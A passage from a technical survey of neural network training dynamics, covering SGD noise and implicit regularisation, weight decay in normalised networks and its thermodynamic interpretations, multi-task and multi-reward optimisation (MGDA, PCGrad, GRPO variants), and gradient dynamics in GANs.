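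Without these corrections, SGD left the path in other directions. The experiment therefore measures a force along one chosen path and does not show that a barrier surrounds each solution. The ends of the path also came from long, noisy training, which may have selected them for being flat.

Di Carlo and colleagues found a similar pattern along straight lines between pairs of networks. Each pair shared the first part of training, then received batches in different orders. As the shared part grew longer, the loss barrier between the networks soon disappeared, but a bump in the curvature remained. This fits the idea that the loss determines the broad region early in training, while noise has more influence on the final position.

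### When training uses each example once

Much of the evidence that small batches improve generalisation comes from networks that pass over the same data many times, but language models see much of their pretraining data only once. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared repeated passes with a single pass, using a ResNet-18 on five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, a ConvNeXt on ImageNet photographs, and GPT-2-small on web text. For ImageNet, they approximated a single pass by ten passes with randomly altered images.

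With repeated data, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first, but runs with small batches eventually overtook them. In single-pass training, runs with larger batches always had the lower loss after the same number of steps. Small batches still saved computation, because each step used fewer examples.

A lower loss might mean that the large-batch runs had found a different kind of solution. To check, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 and switched to 512 after 60% of the steps. The loss dropped sharply and then followed a shifted copy of the curve from a run that had used 512 throughout. They also measured how much two networks' predictions differed, by taking half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. After the switch, the network differed from a large-batch network with the same loss about as much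 as two large-batch networks with different random starts differed from each other. A similar test on the synthetic images gave the same result.

This is strong evidence that, in these settings, the earlier noise had no large lasting effect on the function. The noise may still have changed the weights, and Vyas and colleagues limit their claim to functions. In the two-weight network, for example, noise moves the weights along xy = 1 without changing the output. An average distance may also miss rare differences in behaviour. The language run with the switch lasted only about 4,800 steps, which may be too short for a slow drift along flat directions to have much effect.

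In the newer experiments, Arditi and colleagues used fresh examples at every step, as did Xu and colleagues in most of their tests. Noise still strongly affected the weights of these small models. In the identity task, all the competing solutions compute the same function, so this result is compatible with Vyas and colleagues' finding. In single-pass training, the solution that noise selects may therefore matter mainly when something later changes the weights, such as fine-tuning on other data.

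### Where the modified loss stops working

The modified loss F assumes small steps. On the quadratic L = Sx²/2 without noise, gradient flow on F multiplies x by e^(−ηS(1 + ηS/2)) in the time of one step, while gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − ηS. At ηS = 0.1 these factors are 0.9003 and 0.9. At ηS = 2.1, x shrinks to about 1% of its size in one step under gradient flow on F, but gradient descent diverges. F does not capture the instability behind the edge of stability, so Xu and colleagues claim to explain only a form of sharpening. In one run of a two-layer linear network, Ziyin and colleagues saw the noise term rise late in training as the curvature grew, contrary to the prediction. They attribute this to the higher-order terms that F leaves out.

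Errors in the derivation can also build up over long training. Drift along a flat direction takes on the order of 1/η² steps, and the averaging can introduce an error of order η² at each step, so the errors can add up to something as large as the drift itself. Arditi and colleagues found that the learned layers differed from F's predictions when the inputs and the label noise had covariance matrices with different principal directions. They say they do not yet know when minimising F correctly predicts the outcome of SGD.

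A run may also end before it gets near a minimum of F. Xu and colleagues found that very uneven noise needs very long training to produce its full effect. The common practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end slows the drift further.

Even a correct F would not be enough to work out how much time the weights spend in each region. In physics, a system kept at a constant temperature occupies each state with a probability that depends only on that state's energy and the temperature. Huang and Deng explain that SGD's long-run behaviour need not fit this equilibrium description, because its noise varies with the direction and with the weights.

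## A normalised network with weight decay: an equilibrium that is not a minimum

In many networks, the length of a weight vector has no effect on the output because a normalisation layer cancels it. This layer subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. Batch normalisation computes these over the examples in a batch, and layer normalisation over the units in a layer. Doubling the weights that feed the layer doubles both its inputs and their standard deviation, so the layer's output stays the same.

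If every weight in the network feeds a normalisation layer, the loss is scale invariant, meaning that L(αw) = L(w) for every α > 0. In practice this is only approximate, because the layers add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Many networks also have weights that don't feed a normalisation layer, such as those of the output layer.

The function y²/(x² + y²) is scale-invariant, since it depends only on the angle of (x, y). With a weight-decay penalty, the objective becomes

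y²/(x² + y²) + (λ/2)(x² + y²)

Halving both weights leaves the first term unchanged and divides the second by four. Shrinking the weights therefore always lowers the objective, so the objective has no critical point. It approaches its infimum, zero, as the weights approach the origin, where the loss is undefined. The same holds for any scale-invariant loss with weight decay. Gradient flow on such an objective shrinks the weights towards zero as e^(−λt). In ordinary training, however, their length levels off at a positive value.

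### The balance that sets the length

Rescaling w does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. The gradient also shrinks as the weights grow, since differentiating L(αw) = L(w) gives ∇L(αw) = ∇L(w)/α. If the gradient has norm G when the weights have length 1, it has norm G/r when they have length r.

One step with weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and then adds a perpendicular displacement of length ηG/r. By Pythagoras' theorem,

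rₖ₊₁² = (1 − ηλ)² rₖ² + η²G²/rₖ²

Decay removes about 2ηλr² from the squared length and the gradient step adds η²G²/r². These amounts are equal when

r⁴ = ηG²/(2λ)

With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and G = 1, r⁴ is 100 and r is about 3.16. At that length, each step removes 0.001 from r² and adds 0.001 back.

A step of length ηG/r turns a vector of length r through an angle of about ηG/r², so η/r² is called the effective learning rate. Here it is 0.01, a tenth of the nominal rate. At equilibrium the angle per step is √(2ηλ), which does not depend on G because larger gradients make the weights longer.

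In a normalised network, weight decay controls how fast the direction of the weights changes. It can't restrict which functions the network represents, since every function remains available whatever the length of the weight vector. In a linear classifier trained with AdamW, by contrast, weight decay bounds the largest weight.

The fourth power of the length approaches its equilibrium exponentially, at a rate of 4ηλ per step, which gives a time constant of 5,000 steps in the example. Weights that start at length 10 initially have an effective learning rate of 0.001 and need about 39,000 steps to come within 1% of the equilibrium length. Once the weights reach equilibrium, cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the effective rate to 0.001 at once, but the rate then climbs back to about 0.0032 as decay shortens the weights. The time constant is now 50,000 steps, so a run may well end before the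 rate finishes recovering.

These calculations treat G as constant, which is plausible with random batches because their noise persists near a minimum. With exact gradients, G can fall towards zero, and the weights then shorten. This raises the curvature, which is proportional to 1/r², until it reaches the stability threshold 2/η and oscillations produce a gradient again. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, gives an exact cycle of this kind for y²/(x² + y²). With the η and λ above, the weights can alternate between two points of length √η, about 0.316, at 0.005 radians on either side of the x-axis. The weights therefore need finite steps, but not noise, to keep a nonzero length.

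The modified loss introduced for minibatch noise does predict this length exactly. Its extra term, ηG²/(4r²), grows as the weights shrink, and the sum of this term and the weight decay penalty λr²/2 is lowest at r⁴ = ηG²/(2λ).

For random batches, Itin proves that every stationary state of SGD satisfies

(2ηλ − η²λ²) E[r²] = η² E‖g‖²

where g is the batch gradient and E is an average over the stationary state. The equation makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. It also holds separately for each group of weights with its own normalisation, even if the network has other weights without this invariance. In 114 runs of small image networks that learned their task, the ratio of the two sides, in the version appropriate to each optimiser, had a median of 1.004.

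### Free energy

The length of the weight vector can settle while its direction keeps turning by 0.01 radians per step. With random batches, only the probability distribution of the direction can settle. Predicting that distribution requires a scalar function of distributions rather than of weights.

Physics offers one in the free energy,

F = U − TS

Here U is the mean loss under the distribution, T is a temperature that measures the strength of the noise, and S is the entropy. For a distribution with density ρ, the entropy is the average of −log ρ, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out. The Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−L/T), has the lowest F. Any other distribution has a free energy higher by T times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Gibbs distribution, a measure of difference that is never negative.

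Because of the entropy term, a large region with a higher loss can be as probable as a small region with a lower one. At T = 0.01, a region with 1,000 times the volume is equally probable if its loss is higher by 0.01 × log 1,000, or about 0.07. The effect can be much stronger in many dimensions. A region that is 10% wider in each of 1,000 directions has e⁹⁵ times the volume, which offsets a loss difference of 0.95.

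*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that SGD with a fixed learning rate η minimises the free energy F, with a temperature that rises with η. This can be proved when the steps are small and the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point. If the weights have length 1 and each component of the noise has variance σ², the temperature is ησ²/2. For a scale-invariant network, the effective learning rate replaces η.

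### The ideal-gas description

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics…*, extend this argument to weights whose length can change. They assume a fully scale-invariant network, steps small enough to treat as continuous motion, and Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in every direction perpendicular to the weights. With d weights there are d − 1 such directions. If the noise is much stronger than the average gradient, then G² = σ²(d − 1), and the equilibrium length satisfies

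r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2λ)

The distribution of directions is then a Gibbs distribution with temperature T = ησ²/(2r²).

They show that the whole stationary state minimises a Gibbs energy,

U − TS + λr²/2

This is the average of the original penalised objective, minus TS. The objective has no minimum, but subtracting TS creates one. The area of a sphere of radius r is proportional to r^(d−1), so spreading the same distribution of directions over a sphere of radius r instead of radius 1 adds (d − 1) log r to the entropy. Increasing r therefore lowers −TS but raises the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives r² = T(d − 1)/λ, which agrees with the norm balance.

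When the nominal learning rate is fixed, the temperature depends on r. The temperature must then be held at its equilibrium value while the Gibbs energy is minimised, which requires knowing the norm balance first. If the effective learning rate is fixed instead, the temperature is constant, and minimising the Gibbs energy predicts the length without using the norm balance.

The norm balance becomes the ideal gas law, pV = RT, if we call λ the pressure p, r²/2 the volume V and (d − 1)/2 the gas constant R. This is surprising because a network's weights interact strongly through the loss, whereas the particles of an ideal gas do not interact.

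Sadrtdinov and colleagues first simulated a simple loss in three dimensions with artificial noise that satisfied their assumptions. The mean loss and the entropy matched the exact formulas. They then took a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, modified to be fully scale-invariant, and trained it on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of η and λ, using batches of 128.

The noise in a real network is uneven, so the network's stationary distribution is not e^(−L/T). The researchers therefore replaced the loss with an unknown potential. As a result, they could not check directly whether the network minimised its free energy, but they could test two other predictions.

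The noise strength σ² varied with the training settings, mainly with the product ηλ, contrary to the assumption that it would not. With the measured σ², the predicted length of the weights was accurate except at large η and λ. The measured temperature did not always rise with the learning rate η. At λ = 0.1, it fell as η increased from 0.1 to about 0.3, then rose again.

The second prediction concerned the entropy:

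∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log λ = (d − 1)/2

They estimated the entropy from the distances between 1,000 saved weight vectors. This is too few points to estimate the absolute entropy accurately in 43,692 dimensions, but the equation uses only changes in entropy, and they assumed the bias was roughly constant, so that it would largely cancel. After they smoothed the estimates with a quadratic fit, the two sides of the equation agreed to within about 3%.

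### The same relation from a symmetry

Itin derives the entropy relation without assuming equilibrium, so this agreement is weaker evidence for thermal equilibrium than it looks. If we multiply the weights by √α and the learning rate η by α, and divide the weight decay coefficient λ by α, the product ηλ is unchanged, so decay removes the same fraction of the weights. The gradient is divided by √α and the learning rate is multiplied by α, so the gradient step is multiplied by √α, as the weights are. With the same batches, the weights in the rescaled run therefore have the same direction as in the original at every step.

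The two stationary distributions differ only in the length of the weights, so the entropy rises by ((d − 1)/2) log α. Since log η has risen by log α and log λ has fallen by the same amount, this increase gives the entropy relation. The argument holds for finite steps, any noise distribution and training with momentum. It also holds when the output layer is not scale-invariant, as long as that layer's learning rate and decay stay fixed.

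The 3% agreement therefore supports the entropy estimates and suggests that separate runs reached corresponding stationary states, but it is not evidence of a Gibbs distribution. The symmetry also explains why the measured noise strength depended on the product ηλ.

The gas law has no such protection. Itin tested it on small convolutional networks, including the same narrow ResNet-18. Even when the prediction used the measured noise strength, the squared length under SGD exceeded it by 4–9% when ηλ was at most 0.0001, and by 19–45% when ηλ was between 0.002 and 0.005. Much of the excess arises because the average gradient also lengthens the weights, while the gas law includes only the effect of the noise.

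Finite steps also give directions with different curvatures different temperatures. On a quadratic loss with curvature h, the variance of the weights is larger than the small-step value by a factor of 1/(1 − ηh/2). This factor is 2 at half the stability threshold, so sharp directions are hotter than flat ones even if the noise is the same in all of them. In the networks, the formula worked for the sharpest directions up to about half the threshold. Closer to the threshold, the weights fluctuated about half as much along these directions as the formula predicts.

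### Detailed balance and circulating probability

A distribution can stay constant while probability keeps moving through it. Suppose a walker in a ring of three rooms moves clockwise with probability ⅔ and anticlockwise with probability ⅓ at each step. In the long run, the walker spends a third of the time in each room. Yet clockwise moves between any two neighbouring rooms are twice as common as anticlockwise ones, so the walker keeps circling.

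Detailed balance is the stricter condition that the process moves between every pair of states equally often in both directions, so it looks statistically the same when run backwards. Small-step training satisfies this condition when the noise is equally strong everywhere, but uneven noise can break it, even when the average step is an exact gradient.

Take the loss L = x² + xy + y², and suppose that training uses very small steps with independent noise in the two weights. If the noise in both has temperature T, the stationary density is proportional to e^(−L/T). Now raise the temperature of the noise in x to 5T. The density becomes proportional to

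exp(−(x² + 2xy + 3y²)/(4T))

This distribution does not change over time, but probability circulates clockwise along the ellipses of constant density, completing a turn in about 8.9 units of time. The circulation is an average over many noisy paths, and any single path may not look like a loop.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, gave an early account of such currents in deep learning. They define a potential Φ as −T log ρ, where ρ is the stationary density and T is now η/(2B) for batches of size B. During training, the free energy E[Φ] − TS falls until the distribution of the weights becomes stationary. Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point.

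The free energy is thus a Lyapunov function over distributions, but it is of limited use for prediction because computing Φ requires the stationary distribution. It also leaves out the circulation, since the same density can occur with or without a current, just as x² + y² decreases along both a spiral and a straight path into the origin.

Chaudhari and Soatto found that the noise in small image networks was very uneven, confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the dimensions of weight space. They also trained a small network on reduced MNIST images for 100,000 passes and found slow periodic components in the movement of its weights. They interpreted these as traces of closed loops, but a slow, unfinished drift could produce a similar signal.

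Their claim that uneven noise always drives loops is too broad. In the example, the Hessian's eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so making the noise stronger along the first than along the second would change the stationary distribution without creating a current. For a quadratic loss with Gaussian noise, Itin proves that detailed balance holds exactly when the curvature and noise matrices commute, after a rescaling that accounts for each group's effective learning rate.

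Normalised networks can easily violate this condition. Each group of weights with its own normalisation settles at its own length, and groups with different noise can end up at different temperatures. If the loss couples such groups, probability can circulate between them. Itin simulated two coupled groups whose temperatures differed by a factor of 4.2 and measured a probability current within 2% of the predicted value, even though each group satisfied its norm balance exactly.

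To look for irreversibility in real networks, Itin measured how the curvature along a step changes from the step's start to its end. Swapping the two ends reverses the sign of this change, so its average must be zero under detailed balance. In convolutional networks trained with momentum on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the average was negative in 23 of 24 runs. It was clearly distinguishable from zero in 16 of the 22 runs in which no part of the network had collapsed. These measurements show that the runs were not reversible, but they don't trace where the probability flows. On CIFAR-100, several curvature statistics were still rising, so some of the asymmetry there may have arisen because training had not fully settled.

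## One model trained on two tasks

In every case so far, training had one stated loss, even where noise, step size or weight decay strongly affected the outcome. Many networks are trained on several losses. A driving system may have to label the objects in a street scene and estimate their distance, and a language model may have to be both helpful and safe. Unlike the opposed losses of two networks, these losses share one set of weights, but they can still push those weights in different directions.

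### Pareto optimality

One setting of the weights dominates another if none of its losses is higher and at least one is lower. A setting that no other dominates is Pareto optimal, and the losses of all such settings form the Pareto front. For L₁ = (θ − 1)² and L₂ = (θ + 1)², every θ from −1 to 1 is Pareto optimal, because any move that lowers one loss raises the other.

A setting is Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the gradients, with no negative weights, is zero, so no direction lowers every loss to first order. With a single loss, a Pareto stationary point is just a critical point. Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, but the converse can fail. The survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) notes that, for neural networks, the known algorithms guarantee at most a Pareto stationary point, which may not be Pareto optimal.

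### What a weighted sum can reach

Training on both tasks usually means choosing a weight w and minimising the single objective wL₁ + (1 − w)L₂. In the example, its minimum is at θ = 2w − 1. With equal weights, training therefore reaches θ = 0 from every starting point, and other weights lead to the other Pareto optimal points.

*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) gives the general result that any minimum of a sum of losses with positive weights is Pareto optimal. If the losses are convex, each point on the Pareto front can also be reached with some choice of weights, so no method can beat a sum with well-chosen weights trained to convergence.

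Someone has to choose those weights. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, point out that the choice depends on how much each task matters, which usually nobody has specified, and that searching over weights takes a lot of computation. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) assumes that the weights are known. The right weights also depend on units. If we measure L₁ on a scale that makes it ten times larger, equal weights lead to 0.82 instead of 0.

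When the losses are not convex, minimising a weighted sum can miss part of the Pareto front. Suppose training could end in only three ways, with the loss pairs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). None dominates another, so all three are Pareto optimal. With weight w on the first loss and 1 − w on the second, their weighted sums are 1 − w, w and 0.6. The smaller of 1 − w and w is never above 0.5, so (0.6, 0.6) never has the smallest sum. Near w = ½, a tiny increase in w can switch the minimum from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Minimising the larger of the two losses would select (0.6, 0.6).

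The gap closes if the trained system may choose at random. A policy that produces (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally often has expected losses of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.6, 0.6). *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can find every Pareto optimal policy when policies can be random. In the decision problems of *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is enough for K objectives. But each response from the mixture fails one task completely, whereas (0.6, 0.6) is a compromise every time. A designer who wants every answer to be moderately helpful and moderately safe might prefer the compromise. A weighted sum also puts all outcomes on one scale, so it can't represent preferences that form a cycle.

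### Combining gradients instead of losses

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012 and Sener and Koltun adapted to deep networks, chooses new weights at every step. It computes the two gradients g₁ and g₂ separately, then finds the α between 0 and 1 that makes the combination

d = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂

as short as possible. The solution is

α = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

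or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this value falls outside the range. MGDA then steps against d. If d is zero, the weights are Pareto stationary and training stops. Otherwise a small enough step lowers both losses. *Multiple Wasserstein Gradient Descent Algorithm for Multi-Objective Distributional Optimization* (2025) describes the idea as making the smallest decrease across the objectives as large as possible.

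PCGrad, from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, changes the gradients only when they conflict. If g₁·g₂ is zero or positive, it adds them as usual. If g₁·g₂ is negative, it removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖²) g₂

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₁‖²) g₁

It then steps against g₁′ + g₂′. With more than two tasks, it goes through the other tasks in random order.

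In the example, the gradients at θ = 3 are 4 and 8. They have the same sign, so PCGrad adds them and each step multiplies θ by 1 − 4η. Once θ falls below 1, the gradients have opposite signs. In one dimension the projection then removes both, and training stops. With η = 0.01, a run from 3 stops after 27 steps at 0.996, and a run from −3 stops at −0.996. Larger steps overshoot further, so with η = 0.1 the run from 3 stops at 0.65. MGDA follows the shorter gradient and approaches 1 from 3 and −1 from −3. Descent on the equal-weight sum would converge to 0 from both starts.

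A second weight shows that this is not a peculiarity of one dimension. Add y² to both losses:

L₁ = (x − 1)² + y²,  L₂ = (x + 1)² + y²

The Pareto optimal points form the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). Starting from (4, 3) and taking very small steps, gradient descent on the equal-weight sum ends at (0, 0), MGDA at (1, 0) and PCGrad at (0.5, 0). PCGrad takes the same path as descent on the sum until (0.8, 0.6), on the unit circle, where the gradients begin to conflict. From there it keeps (x² + y² + 1)/x constant at 2.5 until it reaches (0.5, 0), much as gradient flow in the two-weight network conserves the imbalance.

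MGDA has a potential here, the squared distance to the segment, although nobody chose it as an objective. PCGrad has none, because inside the unit circle its Jacobian is not symmetric away from the axes. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, the off-diagonal entries are 2.56 and −0.64. This fits the remark in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step.

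With two tasks and very small steps, MGDA and PCGrad never raise either loss. L₁, L₂ and their sum are therefore all Lyapunov functions, but none of them determines the endpoint. Both methods stop at the first Pareto optimal point they reach, which depends on where training starts. Descent on the sum can keep moving along the Pareto front, because it raises L₁ when doing so lowers L₂ by more.

### Does noise undo the early stop?

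Yu and colleagues proved that PCGrad with two convex losses converges either to the minimum of their sum or to a point where their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. They argue that the second case is unlikely in practice because gradients from random batches are almost never exactly opposite.

A small calculation supports them. At θ = 0.5 in the one-weight example, the gradients are −1 and 3. Suppose each has independent noise spread over many other weights, with a total squared length N. The noise makes the gradients longer without making them conflict more, so PCGrad removes less, and the average step in θ points towards 0 again. It is 70% as long as a step on the plain sum if N = 1, but only 1.4% as long if N = 0.01. So the sum predicts where θ settles given enough noise and time, but when there is little noise, a run may end long before θ gets there.

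Yu and colleagues argue for PCGrad on grounds of speed. They say that conflict does harm when one gradient is much larger than the other and the loss is strongly curved, because a plain step then helps one task less, and damages the other more, than the gradients indicate. They proved that under such conditions one PCGrad step reaches a loss at least as low as a plain step does. But the theorem also requires a learning rate of at least 2/ℓ, where ℓ is a lower bound on the curvature along the plain step. If the curvature is constant along that step, a plain step of this size does not lower the loss. The theorem therefore compares PCGrad with plain steps at or beyond the edge of stability, and does not show an advantage at smaller ones.

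### Tests against the sum

Sener and Koltun reported that MGDA clearly outperformed all their baselines, and Yu and colleagues reported absolute improvements of more than 30% in multi-task reinforcement learning. Two papers in 2022 tested whether such gains remain when the baseline is better tuned.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, weighted all task losses equally in the sum and tuned ordinary regularisation, such as a penalty on large network parameters, for every method. They selected models on validation data and reported test results, whereas several earlier papers had reported validation results. One benchmark was CelebA, which has 200,000 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes to predict.

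| Method on CelebA | Test accuracy | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 90.90% | 290 s |
| Random weights at each step | 90.99% | 300 s |
| PCGrad | 90.93% | 10,200 s |
| MGDA | 90.22% | 700 s |

The differences among the first three are within the uncertainty of three runs. No method clearly beat the sum on pairs of overlaid digits, street scenes or simulated robot tasks either. With 50 robot tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher than the sum's, but a run took more than a week instead of about 15 hours.

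Kurin and colleagues suggest that the gradient methods act as regularisers, partly because they can stop where the summed loss could still fall. In CelebA runs without other regularisation, the gradient of the summed loss was larger near the end of training with MGDA than when the sum was minimised directly, and the gradient methods overfitted later.

Xin and colleagues trained 54 small transformers to translate English into both French and Chinese, one for each combination of nine weightings of the sum and six learning rates. They gave the gradient methods the same batch size and number of steps, and tuned their learning rates too. All the gradient methods ended on the front that the weighted sums had traced out. In most runs the weights these methods assigned to the tasks barely changed, so in effect they trained on a nearly fixed sum.

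When Romanian replaced Chinese, the model had 610,000 training examples for Romanian and 41 million for French. The training losses still formed a front, but on test data one weighting, near 0.3 and 0.7, was best for both languages. The gradient methods used nearly equal weights and generalised worse. Computing separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using that time to train a model four times as deep improved results in both languages.

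Tuning may explain many of the earlier gains. For one translation model, the choice of which three learning rates to search caused six to seven times as much variation as the choice of random seed. On CelebA, published error rates for the plain sum ranged from 8.71% to 9.99%, a wider spread than most papers report between methods.

The two papers differ on how to weight the losses. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient even on street scenes, where one loss was about ten times the other. On the same dataset, Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. Both results are evidence that gradient combination is unnecessary, but only Xin and colleagues' result implies that the choice of weights matters. Their search took a lot of computation, and they did not settle the question for reinforcement learning.

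More recent work has not settled the dispute. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that well-chosen fixed weights can match or beat the more complex methods. It reports that good weights tend to make the tasks' gradients similar in size, and uses this to choose weights without a full search. Measurements designed for gradient methods may therefore be useful even if the final training uses a sum. *SIMS* (2026) also avoids separate gradients because of the computing resources they need, but it replaces the linear sum with another scalar because a linear sum can miss non-convex parts of the front.

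By contrast, *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) reports that PCGrad increased the gains from three methods of choosing which images to label. The best gain rose from 8.2% to 10.5%. The paper compared PCGrad with standard training under AdamW, so the result doesn't separate the effect of projection from that of better task weights.

### Language models with several rewards

Training a language model on several rewards usually means adding them up. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a calibrated weighted sum and gives the example of Kimi k1.5, which combines correctness, a learned reward and response length. The difficulty is stopping one reward from dominating the gradient.

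Even when the weight on each reward is fixed, the training method can change what the summed reward encourages. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages that response. If a group has two responses and one earns nothing, the other gets an advantage of 1 whether it earns one reward or two. *GDPO* (2026) identifies this collapse and normalises each reward separately before adding, so the better response gets 1 for earning one reward and 2 for earning two. A final normalisation across the whole batch keeps the difference.

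Preserving the distinction doesn't always produce a more accurate model. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) compares GRPO, GDPO and its own method, WAS-PO. With four rewards, the average area under the training reward curve was 1.116 for GRPO, 1.257 for GDPO and 1.306 for WAS-PO. Accuracy on held-out questions was in the opposite order, at about 0.52, 0.52 and 0.49, although only two runs of each had held-out scores. With three rewards and seven runs, GDPO and WAS-PO were both more accurate on average than GRPO, whose results varied widely. Accuracy was only one of the rewards, so a higher total reward could come from format or length instead.

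Other methods change the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) does this because responses soon stop differing in correctness but continue to differ in format. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses gradients to set the weights, which is closer to MGDA. Averaged over the Pareto front, it beat fixed weights under GRPO and under REINFORCE, an older method. Under RLOO, a relative of REINFORCE, it improved conciseness and clarity. This is the most direct evidence that gradient information helps in language models, but the average can rise even if some trade-offs don't improve. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points out that most of these methods still give every token in a response the same advantage. It instead assigns each reward's advantage to particular tokens.

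Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that adding rewards together makes them compete within each update. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each reward and one for failures. All the policies share a single model, which receives a different learned prefix for each policy. PRISM then combines the policies' scores for the next token, using weights that a user can change after training.

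On science questions, PRISM's overall score beat the best baseline by 17.8 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 8.0 on a Qwen model of the same size and 0.6 on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the best baseline was GRPO on the plain sum. Much of the 17.8-point lead came from answer format. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 81% of the DeepSeek model's answers had the required format under PRISM and 26% under GDPO, while accuracy was 33% under PRISM and 28% under GDPO. The GDPO baseline may also have been weaker than the original GDPO, since the formula Liang and colleagues give normalises the total again within each group, which would erase the difference in the two-response example.

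PRISM also has a single objective. Liang and colleagues derive the combined policy as the exact optimum of a weighted sum of rewards, minus penalties for failing any of them and for moving away from a reference policy. In practice, training the parts separately may produce a different policy from training directly on that objective. An update for any one reward changes the network that all the parts share, but updates for the failure policy change only its own prefix.

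## Generator against discriminator: two losses and no common landscape

When two tasks share one set of weights, a weighted sum of their losses gives training a single objective. The sum is no help when the losses are exactly opposed, because with equal weights it is zero everywhere. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, pose this problem. A GAN consists of two networks with separate weights. The generator turns random numbers into artificial samples, such as images. The discriminator receives real and artificial samples and estimates the probability D that each one is real. Its loss is the usual one for classification:

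L_D = −E[log D(real)] − E[log(1 − D(fake))]

In the original GAN, the generator's loss is L_G = −L_D, which makes training a zero-sum game. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that, in practice, the generator usually minimises −E[log D(fake)] instead. This loss has the same critical points and is meant to give stronger gradients early in training, but the two players' losses no longer sum to zero.

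Both versions are differentiable games. Each player has its own weights and a smooth loss that may depend on every player's weights. If both players take gradient steps at once, training follows −F, where F combines the gradient of L_G in the generator's weights and the gradient of L_D in the discriminator's weights into one vector. The game has a critical point wherever F is zero. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its own loss by changing its own weights alone. At a local Nash equilibrium, this need only hold for small changes. Ideally, a GAN reaches an equilibrium where the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data and the discriminator cannot tell generated data from real data.

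Letcher notes that every continuous dynamical system arises as gradient descent in some differentiable game. With one weight per player, we can construct such a game by giving each player a loss whose slope in its own weight produces the motion we want. Any general guarantee about where games settle would therefore have to hold for every continuous dynamical system.

### The bilinear game

Suppose every real sample is the number 0 and the generator always outputs the number x. The discriminator gives an input z the score yz, where a higher score means "more likely to be fake". The generator's loss is the score of its own output, and the discriminator's loss is the negative of that score:

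L₁ = xy,  L₂ = −xy

The first player controls x and the second controls y. The only Nash equilibrium is (0, 0), where the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives every input the same score. Gidel and colleagues derive a game of this form from a Wasserstein GAN with a linear generator and discriminator. In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator outputs unbounded scores instead of probabilities.

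Here F = (y, −x), which is the earlier spiral field (2x + y, −x + 2y) without the 2x and 2y terms that pulled the weights inward. Under gradient flow, the weights therefore circle the equilibrium once every 2π units of time. When x and y are both positive, the generator lowers x while the discriminator raises y. Once x is negative, the discriminator starts to lower y, and once y is negative, the generator raises x again.

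Finite steps make this worse. If both players step at the same time, (x, y) moves to (x − ηy, y + ηx), and the squared radius x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the radius grows by a factor of 1.64 in 100 steps. A smaller learning rate only delays the divergence, because over a training time t the radius still grows by a factor of about e^(ηt/2).

The order of the updates also matters. If the discriminator updates after the generator, using the new x, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so for η below 2 the weights stay on an ellipse. At η = 0.1 the radius varies by about 5%. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves for a wider class of opposed games that alternating steps keep the players' choices bounded and cycling. Gidel and colleagues show that with alternating steps the average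 position approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/(ηt) after t steps. With simultaneous steps, even the average diverges.

### Looking one step ahead

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, makes the weights themselves converge. It takes a trial step, computes the gradients at the trial point, and then applies those gradients to the original weights. In the bilinear game the result is

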